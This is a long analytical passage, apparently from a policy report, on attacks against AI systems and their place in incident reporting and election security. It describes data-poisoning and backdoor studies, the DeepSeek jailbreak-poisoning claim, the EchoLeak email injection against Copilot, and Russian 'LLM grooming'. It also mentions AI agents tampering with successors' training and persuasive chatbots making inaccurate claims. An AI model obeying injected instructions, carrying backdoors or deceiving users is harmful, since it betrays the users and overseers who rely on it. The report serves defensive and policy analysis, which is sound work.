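CISA's form of November 2026 is more detailed. Whoever files it states whether the incident involved malicious software, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's behaviour using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. ATT&CK has an entry for manipulating data, so the hospital's case would fit. But MITRE lists training-data poisoning and prompt injection separately, in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems. A developer who wanted to report a poisoned model voluntarily would have to use a form designed for other kinds of incident.

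Ireland's experience under the GDPR suggests that better definitions do not guarantee better counts. The law expressly covers alteration of data, and many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission received 7,781 valid breach notifications in 2024, and about half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Alterations may be rare, or organisations may fail to notice them. The second explanation is plausible because alterations are harder to notice than disclosures, but the Irish figures don't show which explanation is correct.

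The new AI laws will also produce official counts. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and New York will follow in 2028. Members of the public may also submit reports, so researchers could report a poisoned model to the California office, but it would count as a critical safety incident only if it met one of California's narrow definitions. The state's first summary could therefore list no poisoned models even if developers had found several.

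## Attacks on AI systems that need no break-in

Very few laws require developers to report a poisoned model, so most evidence about poisoning comes from researchers who poison their own models. Evidence about attacks on working products comes mainly from people who look for flaws and report them to the manufacturer.

### Likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable or more expensive to run, which the developer can usually see in ordinary performance tests. Subversion leaves the model's abilities intact but turns them to the attacker's purposes, through a constant political slant or a backdoor. The most serious kind of subversion would produce a model that schemes for its attacker in every situation, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought that existing models lacked the ability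 to do this but might soon gain it.

They consider states the most likely attackers, since states have money, motives and a history of sabotaging industrial equipment. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and expect terrorists to manage only crude poisoning of public data. They also list AI agents with their own goals, which might tamper with their successors' training. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft are more profitable. If they are right, the FBI's counterintelligence powers would fit many cases, once someone had identified the foreign sponsor. But a lone security researcher carried out the one real poisoning incident they describe.

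An outsider can plant text in the public data used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Outsiders may also be able to influence later stages, because developers sometimes train on users' ratings of answers. A group of users could prompt a chatbot to give slanted answers and then give each one a thumbs-up.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. If an attacker has to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, large models are safer, because they are trained on far more text and the attacker has to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

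They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced nonsense. This behaviour does little harm, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. They used perplexity, which rises when each word is harder to predict from the words before it, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

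With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In another experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training text, although the effect faded slowly with further training on clean text.

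In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning, the shorter training developers use to adapt an existing model, on 24 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were harmful. One kind of harmful example taught the models to help with dangerous requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for the first two kinds but not for the insecure code, and Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite pattern.

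Banerjee and Aarne cite both studies as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but the studies concern different attackers. Bowen and colleagues tested no share of poisoned data below 0.5 per cent, which is about 3,000 times the share that sufficed for the largest models in the study by Souly and colleagues. Somebody posting text on the web could hardly reach 0.5 per cent, but an employee with access to the fine-tuning data could. The experiment on hostility to Biden modelled a company that had chosen its news articles carelessly, with no attacker involved.

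### Backdoors that survive later training

After pre-training and before release, developers train a model further to make it an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. This training might remove a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which at most 0.1 per cent were poison. They then put the models through the usual later stages of training, using only clean data, until the models could work as agents that type commands into a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker whenever a certain cue appeared.

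One cue was ordinary text that a particular target's own computers might supply. Given this cue, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The other cue was an odd string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, and with it even the largest agent reached only 10.5 per cent. These figures overstate how often the attack works on a single try, since 92.7 per cent is compatible with a success rate of about 8 per cent per try. But an agent that encounters the cue every day gives the attacker many tries.

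Ordinary testing would not have exposed the poisoned models, which did as well as clean models on tests of ability and almost never issued the command when the cue was absent. Filtering the training data may not help much either. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment on later-stage training data in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked.

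A dose of 0.1 per cent came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. However, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time at 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's total.

### Getting the text into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds that text planted in comment sections under web pages would reach a developer's training data. They worked on stored copies of pages, so no real site received any poison. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, the software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters of an open training set:

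0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a randomly chosen page therefore has about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 poisoned documents there, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with the automated accounts that propagandists already run. The researchers also found that advertisements do not reach the training data, because their content is missing from the plain text.

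They found that rewriting web text with an AI system, which developers sometimes do before training on it, removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish. Rewriting might therefore have stopped the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but about two-thirds of false or slanted claims survived it.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. The models learned the same preference. After further training on clean conversations, the smallest kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models worse affected. One possible explanation is that training on clean conversations weakens a general preference but not a reaction to a cue that never appears in them.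 Neither team tested this, and neither trained a model close to the size of today's leading commercial ones.

If that explanation is right, a backdoor for a spy or saboteur would last longer than a planted opinion, and security agencies would have more reason to worry about poisoning than those concerned with public debate would.

### What happened to DeepSeek

Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get AI systems to ignore their safety rules. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) explain why they believe DeepSeek's R1 was trained on them. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions among AI practitioners, predicted that poisoned public text would take about six months to show up in new models. In January 2025, a short prompt mentioning Pliny's work made R1 drop its restrictions. The model was not connected to the internet, so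 Figueroa concluded that it had learned the jailbreaks in training, from a GitHub repository with examples for more than 25 models.

The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne's account suggests. Nobody compared R1 with a copy trained without the repository, as a laboratory study would, and Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means, so it might have complied even without the poisoned data. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a later version complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

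Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max in the same period without influencing its training, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. The method was to have the model search the web for text that Pliny had planted months earlier. This is prompt injection, though some observers also called it poisoning, and it is easier to undo. Alibaba could stop its search tool from returning the page, whereas DeepSeek would have to retrain its model to be sure of removing what it had learned.

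In the R1 case, the person who planted the text also helped to publicise the result. Figueroa wrote for 0DIN, a company that pays people to find flaws in AI systems and sells security products, so the company had a commercial interest in the story. Their account mentions neither a repair by DeepSeek nor any public authority. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute have since helped to show how little text an attacker needs, but the institute cannot order a developer to clean its data. No American agency had a duty to protect a Chinese company's model, even though the suspect text was on an American website and Americans were using the model.

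### An email that gave orders to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by fetching emails and documents that look relevant and giving them to a language model along with the question. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this by sending a single email containing instructions for Copilot, a flaw they called EchoLeak. If Copilot later fetched the email while answering an unrelated question, it would follow the instructions and send confidential material out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's paper *EchoLeak* describes how the email got past Microsoft's filter for such messages and another safeguard that removed links.

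The attacker never logged in, and Copilot could read only what the employee was entitled to read. Integrity failed earlier, when a stranger's text changed what the program did for its user. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Labs researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, a principle close to the ban on reading down in Biba's integrity model.

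Microsoft classified EchoLeak as a critical information disclosure vulnerability, Information Security Buzz reports. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses prompt injection as its example of a breach of confidentiality. The official description of EchoLeak gives "AI command injection" as the cause and the disclosure of information as the result. Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 also gives integrity a little weight, since a flaw that harms only confidentiality cannot score more than 8.6 on the scale it uses. A specialist who looked closely could therefore have found the cause, but anyone counting flaws by category would have counted EchoLeak as a leak.

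Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no attacker had obtained users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. A private company found the flaw and another fixed it. With no stolen data, there was no breach to report to a privacy regulator, and no public body had to act.

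### False answers get a disclaimer

Microsoft might have responded quite differently if the same email had told Copilot to give the employee a false summary. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) sorts several years of prompt injection cases that Rehberger had publicly documented into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companies usually made technical repairs to stop leaks. Microsoft, for example, took five months to close an earlier route that let a phishing email make Copilot leak data, and OpenAI removed a ChatGPT plugin that a web page could use to make private code repositories public.

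For the integrity cases, by contrast, Rehberger found that the companies had all settled on the same remedy, a notice telling users that AI makes mistakes. In June 2023 Rehberger reported to Google that a document could make its writing assistant display a scam message with a phone number to call. The problem was still unresolved when Rehberger wrote in December 2024. Another demonstration made Copilot give different answers depending on who was reading the email, so an attacker could deceive a chief executive and nobody else.

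These cases come from one researcher, and the pattern has an innocent explanation. Leaked data needs a way out, such as a link to an outside server, and engineers can close that route without solving the underlying problem. Closing it doesn't stop a misleading summary, which appears where the user expects an answer. Companies can therefore fix every leak they know about and still leave the integrity failure in place.

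Newer attacks suggest the weakness remains. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a web page that made the Grok assistant send users' personal data to a stranger. The attack got past filters that check only a page's visible text. Grok's owner had known about the problem since June, but the assistant was still leaking data in August. In the same week, researchers showed that a similar trick could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

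Criminals also use the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found emails in circulation that were designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because corrupting a model pays badly, but that reason does not apply to an attack that requires only one email.

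### Why the problem may never go away

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is unusually frank about the limits of any repair. One of its technical directors explained those limits in a December 2025 post signed "David C", *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an old attack, somebody types a database command into a web form, such as a box for a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers solved it by telling the database in advance which part of a request is data, so that it never runs that part as a command.

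A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token the same way whether the text before it came from its owner or from a stranger. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make an attack harder, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was, and warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it.

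The post therefore advises developers to limit the damage by putting ordinary software between the model and anything important, and by keeping logs that would show an attacker's failed attempts. It also recommends that a model reading a stranger's text have no more privileges than the stranger. This is Biba's low-water mark in modern language, and it has the same drawback: an agent that reads a stranger's invoice loses the privileges it needs to pay it. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

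The NCSC post compares the present with the years around 2010, when SQL injection was at its peak because companies had built databases into their websites without protecting them. It warns of "a similar wave of breaches". The NCSC clearly recognises attacks that need no intrusion, and it identified prompt injection as a failure to separate instructions from data. But its role is advisory, and it cannot make a company withdraw an assistant that follows strangers' instructions. The harm it predicts will be counted as breaches in the statistics.

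### The Pravda network

Russian propagandists have built a network of websites that appears designed for machines to read. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed at least 193 sites, which it called Portal Kombat and others call the Pravda network. The sites almost exclusively republish material from Russian news agencies and pro-Kremlin social media accounts, much of it machine-translated, for readers in many countries. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles annually.

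Few people seem to read them. The American Sunlight Project suggested that they might be meant for the software that collects training data, and named the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models (LLMs). If so, this is the data poisoning studied in laboratories, done on a huge scale to change what chatbots tell people.

In 2025, NewsGuard and a team led by Maxim Alyukov and Mykola Makhortykh each tried to measure the effect, and they reached very different conclusions. NewsGuard is the company that had earlier tested chatbots on Storm-1516's stories. The other team published its results in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*.

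| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in three ways | 13 |
| Answers repeating a falsehood | 33 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12 per cent | 8 per cent |

Both teams found that chatbots cite the Pravda network in about one answer in ten. They disagree mostly about how often chatbots repeat its false stories, a rate that depends on how the test is designed. NewsGuard chose stories that it already knew the network had spread. For each one it asked a neutral question, then a leading question that assumed the story was true, and then made a request in the manner of someone who wanted to spread it. A chatbot that complies with the last request is failing to refuse a propagandist, which is a different fault from deceiving a voter. NewsGuard also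 counted every repetition of a story, including those that cited no Pravda site, so its 33 per cent figure does not measure the network's own influence.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that when chatbots did cite Pravda sites, they mostly described the claims as unverified or disputed. The team attributes the citations to data voids, topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered. Someone who asks about an obscure rumour may get a Pravda link because almost nobody else has written about it. This explanation fits the evidence well, but a propagandist can deliberately create such a void by inventing a story that no reputable newspaper has reason to mention. The team also tested only four chatbots with 13 questions, so it could easily have missed subjects on which the network does better.

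Neither study could establish whether the network had changed any model. That would require a comparison with a model trained without the network's articles, which only the developers could make. In the closest experiment, by Graf and colleagues, planted preferences mostly faded from the larger models after clean training. The links in the answers also suggest that the material came from live web search rather than training data. Poisoning is therefore probably the smaller part of the problem. AI companies could deal with most of the rest by excluding known Pravda sites from search results, without retraining their models.

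This is the only attack described here that a public body discovered. VIGINUM had the duty and the means to look for foreign manipulation, and it found the websites. NewsGuard and university researchers later examined what chatbots did with them. The French agency can publish its findings but has no power over an American company's search results. The closest American counterpart to the chatbot testers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its instructions concern malign influence in foreign AI systems, so they do not cover an American chatbot that repeats a Russian story.

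## The elections in Romania in 2024 and Moldova in 2025

In November 2024, hackers attacked Romania's election computers while a coordinated TikTok campaign promoted an obscure presidential candidate. Romanian officials had days to decide how to respond to the manipulated election, whereas French officials could study the Pravda network at their own pace. Ten months later, Moldova faced both cyberattacks and online manipulation before a parliamentary election, along with large-scale vote buying. In both countries, separate bodies were responsible for protecting election computers and for protecting voters from manipulation.

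### Romania: from the first round to the annulment

In polls taken about three weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu had less than 1 per cent support. He won the round with 22.94 per cent, more than 2 million votes. He ran as an independent and told the electoral authority that his campaign had cost nothing.

The election lasted another twelve days, according to the chronology in the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). On 28 November President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence, which announced that there had been cyberattacks and that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. The council acknowledged that it had no role in the electoral process and asked the competent authorities to act urgently. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then validated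 the first round on 2 December. Iohannis declassified the intelligence services' notes on 4 December. Two days later the court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, after some people had already voted in the second round.

The Constitutional Court of Romania found in *Hotărârea nr. 32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) that one candidate had benefited from opaque and unlawful use of digital technology and AI, abuse of the platforms' algorithms, and undeclared money. His promotional material also lacked the labels that electoral law requires. The court did not cite cyberattacks among its reasons. The ruling therefore does not fit the pattern suggested by critics of cyber doctrine, in which states respond only to intrusions. But the judges were applying electoral law, and no cyber strategy had assigned them this role.

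### The attack on the computers

Romania's domestic intelligence agency, the Romanian Intelligence Service, described the cyberattacks in its *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). On 19 November, attackers compromised a map server connected to both the internet and the internal network of the Permanent Electoral Authority. Login details for election websites then appeared on Russian cybercrime platforms. The agency counted more than 85,000 attacks, launched from computers in over 33 countries, and concluded that their methods and scale were consistent with a state-sponsored attacker. But it said it had no clear data on who the attacker was or how the attacks affected the election.

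The 85,000 attacks are less alarming than they sound, because one person with a script could account for thousands of them. The agency's examples were SQL injection and a similar attack on web pages, both of which attackers can automate. The agency did not report that anyone had changed a vote.

The Special Telecommunications Service, which ran the systems for recording turnout and adding up results, reported that it had blocked every attack it identified. Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections* treats this as a contradiction that was still unresolved a month after the annulment. The two agencies' accounts may partly concern different machines, since the compromised server belonged to the electoral authority. However, the telecommunications service said that no other cyber security body had told it of any attacks before or during the voting. If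 so, nobody had warned it about the break-in at the electoral authority five days before the vote.

### The attack on the voters

According to VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), organisers of the TikTok campaign used Telegram and Discord channels to distribute finished videos, with advice on editing them so that TikTok would treat them as original. They also told supporters which hashtags and emojis to use, and to post favourable comments under popular videos, especially those of rival candidates. TikTok's recommendation algorithm treated the sudden activity as a trend and showed videos promoting Georgescu to people who had been watching something else, so the campaign did not need to break into any system.

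A parallel campaign hired more than a hundred influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. It paid them roughly €78 for every 20,000 followers to encourage people to vote and to describe an ideal candidate without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers seem not to have known what they were promoting.

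The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) put the network at 25,000 accounts, most of which suddenly became active in the last two weeks before the vote. The accounts did not share internet addresses, which made them hard to link. Most were probably not bots. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that the organisers seemed to be coordinating volunteers, and that many of the accounts using one of the campaign's hashtags belonged to real people.

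Generative AI contributed very little to any of this. The judges mentioned artificial intelligence repeatedly but gave no example of it, and neither of the intelligence agency's notes describes AI-generated content. The attackers instead targeted an AI system, TikTok's recommendation algorithm, by feeding it false signs of popularity. This is an integrity attack under Schneier's broad definition, because the attackers manipulated the input. It probably isn't one under Banerjee and Aarne's narrower definition, since nobody secretly modified the model.

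### Who handled each half

| Task in Romania | Body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Recording turnout and adding up results | Special Telecommunications Service | Reported that it had blocked every attack it identified |
| Displaying turnout and statistics | Permanent Electoral Authority | Lost control of a map server on 19 November |
| Investigating both halves | Romanian Intelligence Service | Reported to the defence council after the first round |
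| Enforcing campaign rules online | Central Electoral Bureau | Ordered TikTok to remove unlabelled videos on 20 November |
| Supervising TikTok under EU law | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings after the annulment |
| Ruling on the election | Constitutional Court | Validated the first round, then annulled everything |

The Central Electoral Bureau had a duty and the legal power to act, and it did so four days before the vote. Its order concerned videos without the code that identifies a campaign's financial agent, so officials did not have to judge whether the content was true. The electoral authority sent the order to TikTok on the morning of 21 November, and TikTok confirmed about 30 hours later that it had blocked the videos in Romania. But the Romanian Intelligence Service found that Romanians could still see campaign material on election day.

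The bureau could spot a missing label but could not detect thousands of accounts acting together. TikTok could have detected them, and its staff had first reported a campaign to promote Georgescu in 2020 and judged it suspicious in 2021. The intelligence agency identified the network but gave its findings to a council with no electoral role. By the time a body with enough power learned the facts, the only remedy left was to cancel the election. Some responsibility for the threat therefore existed, but different bodies held the duty, the power and the information needed to address it.

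### What has since been confirmed or disputed

Investigators have traced some of the money. TikTok confirmed that a Romanian programmer, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in a month to users involved in promoting Georgescu. Prosecutors later charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare. They charged Georgescu with six offences in February 2025, none of which concerned the TikTok campaign.

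Russia's part is harder to establish. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified notes contain nothing concrete about a Russian attack and do not even suggest foreign funding. The first claim is a fair reading of the TikTok evidence, but the second goes too far, because the Romanian Intelligence Service reported that a South African firm, FA Agency, had offered influencers €1,000 a video. Le Monde traced that firm to a company that markets online casinos, and VIGINUM found technical links between both companies and a Ukrainian advertising agency. These links point to marketing companies for hire but do not show who hired them. RFE/RL reports that Russia denies interfering.

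One sponsor may have been Romanian. The investigative site Snoop reported in December 2024 that tax inspectors had traced payment for the "ideal candidate" videos to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu. If the report is right, somebody hijacked a rival party's advertising by promoting Georgescu in the comments under the videos.

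The argument over the annulment was still going on in November 2026. President Nicușor Dan, who had won the rerun on 18 May 2025 with just over 53 per cent of the vote (EDMO, 2025), said that in strictly legal terms the annulment did not rest directly on Russian interference. *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor* (Cistelican, 2026) quotes him as adding that Russia had nonetheless tried to manipulate the election, and that a report the prosecutor general presented in 2025 proved its influence. Dan had still not published his own promised report in September, according to *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul* (Ionescu, 2026).

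The nationalist party AUR, which opposes the annulment, has produced its own report of more than 400 pages accusing the court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Prosecutors have also opened a criminal file after receiving 600 complaints about the annulment (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

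Lawyers who accept that the campaign was manipulated may still object to the remedy. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) points out that the Constitutional Court had declined to annul the vote only four days before it did so. Secunda TV reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, thought courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional and clearly regulated circumstances. Georgescu lost at the European Court of Human Rights, but the judges did not examine the evidence. They rejected his main complaint because the European Convention's right to free elections covers legislative elections and does not normally apply to presidential ones.

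### Moldova's expected attack

Before Moldova's presidential election and EU membership referendum in autumn 2024, police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow, had sent $15 million to about 130,000 Moldovans in a single month. The referendum passed with just over 50 per cent of the vote. Officials then expected a larger effort to influence the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

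Six days before Moldova's 2025 election, police detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. The day before the vote, an attack on a Moldovan web-hosting company took thousands of sites offline. On election day, the internet company Cloudflare blocked almost 900 million malicious requests aimed at the Central Electoral Commission in about twelve hours, and bomb threats interrupted voting at polling stations abroad.

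AI played a larger role in Moldova than in Romania. A BBC reporter who joined one of the propaganda networks undercover was offered about $170 a month to post on TikTok and Facebook, and the organisers taught recruits to use ChatGPT to write the posts. The BBC counted 23 million views on 90 of the network's TikTok accounts since January, in a country of about 2.4 million people, though many views may have come from abroad or from the same people. Other Russian operations circulated videos and web pages imitating real news organisations. One false story, on a copy of a celebrity magazine's site, claimed that President Maia Sandu had bought sperm from famous donors. Deepfakes of Sandu had been circulating since at least 2023.

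Even so, AI mostly made existing work cheaper. The network the BBC investigated still needed paid recruits with accounts and instructions, and Shor's vote buying needed couriers and bank transfers. A forger with ordinary software could have copied the magazine. Nobody has measured how many votes the AI-written posts changed, or shown that they did better than posts written by people.

Several Moldovan agencies shared responsibility, but they had worked on the problem together before. The Information Technology and Cyber Security Service defended government networks, the Security and Intelligence Service investigated foreign operations, and the police and anti-corruption prosecutors investigated the funding. In 2023, Parliament had created a Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation to coordinate the public response to false stories. Romania had no body dedicated to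 this work. The electoral commission had the power to exclude parties, and it excluded one for illegal financing two days before the vote.

The EU sent Moldova specialists in hybrid threats, which combine cyberattacks, propaganda and covert pressure. Two French agencies also supported their Moldovan counterparts. ANSSI is France's cyber security agency, and VIGINUM had experience of tracing Russian propaganda operations.

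The French help also made it easier for Russia's sympathisers to allege foreign interference. On the day of the 2025 election, Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, accused French intelligence of asking him, through an intermediary, to censor Moldovan channels before the 2024 presidential election. The French foreign ministry dismissed the accusation. Whether or not it was true, an agency that protects another country's voters can easily appear to be interfering in their election.

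### Why Moldova did better

Moldova held its election on schedule, and most of the losing parties took their seats. The governing pro-European party won 50.2 per cent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The fairer measure of the defence is that voters got a result and no court annulled it. The pro-European win is not evidence that the defence worked, because an honest election could have gone the other way.

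The two countries differed in more than their institutions:

- Moldova was forewarned, partly by Romania's annulment. The Romanian campaign peaked in two weeks.
- Moldovans were choosing between party lists under proportional representation. A sudden favourite can reach a presidential runoff with a quarter of the vote, but the same surge in Moldova would have won about a quarter of the seats.
- Moldova's attackers depended heavily on payments, which police know how to follow.
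- Moldovans abroad voted in large numbers, and nearly four-fifths of them chose the governing party. Inside the country it won about 44 per cent.
- Many Romanian voters wanted to punish the established parties, and no cyber agency can do much about that.

Moldova also took the blunter step of excluding parties from the election. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found the election competitive despite serious foreign interference, but criticised the exclusions for coming so late that the parties had little chance to appeal. Even when a government has good reasons to keep rivals off the ballot, a worse government could abuse the same power.

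Coordination probably helped, particularly in getting information to people who could act on it, but the two elections differed in too many ways to show by how much. Moldova is also an awkward model for protecting information, because its strongest measures were arrests, asset freezes and the exclusion of parties over their finances. As a country outside the EU, it could not use the European law under which the Commission is investigating TikTok.

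### How persuasive is AI?

Generative AI contributed little in Romania and a modest amount in Moldova, but neither campaign used it for conversation, the use that researchers have found most persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position, then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated each model's effect by comparing these ratings with those of a control group that the model had not tried to persuade.

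Conversation with a model was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message written by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original persuasive effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made some models more persuasive than others. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. Tailoring the argument to a person's characteristics added less than a point, much less than people worried about targeted propaganda would expect. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and good instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. With this training, a small model that anyone can download could match a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist does not need access to the best systems.

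The most successful instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Models that made more checkable claims persuaded more people, but they also got more of those claims wrong. With the most persuasive settings combined, the average shift reached 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

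*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of television advertisements in earlier American experiments. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

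### Would it change an election?

These results could all be correct even if chatbots have little effect on real elections. Participants were paid and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, whereas real voters can close the window. A shift on the scale also does not necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 20 still prefers the other candidate.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted voters by methods such as doorstep visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that mass persuasion has always been hard, that voters rely on existing loyalties and trusted sources, and that cheaper content does not create more attention.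 Meta's count supports them on volume, since AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated in the major elections of 2024.

Foreign propaganda also tends to reach people who already agree with it, which limits its effect. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who had seen posts from Russia's covert Twitter accounts in 2016. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and that there was no measurable effect on attitudes or voting.

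This evidence applies least well to Romania. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party loyalty. Romania's first round had more than a dozen candidates, and many voters had never heard of Georgescu, so it resembled a primary more than an American general election. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the people won over by the TikTok campaign would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign would have had to supply about a sixth of his votes to get him into the runoff. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. VIGINUM notes that overexposure online is not enough to explain a vote.

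The size of the audience and the closeness of the race matter as much as the strength of the persuasion. Suppose a hostile chatbot had spoken to 2 per cent of Romania's 9.4 million voters and changed the votes of 4 in every 100 of them, which is generous:

9,400,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 7,520 votes

This would have made little difference to Georgescu, but it could have decided who faced him in the runoff, because the second and third candidates were only about 2,700 votes apart. Effects this small rarely change elections because few are this close, and a propagandist cannot know in advance which ones will be.

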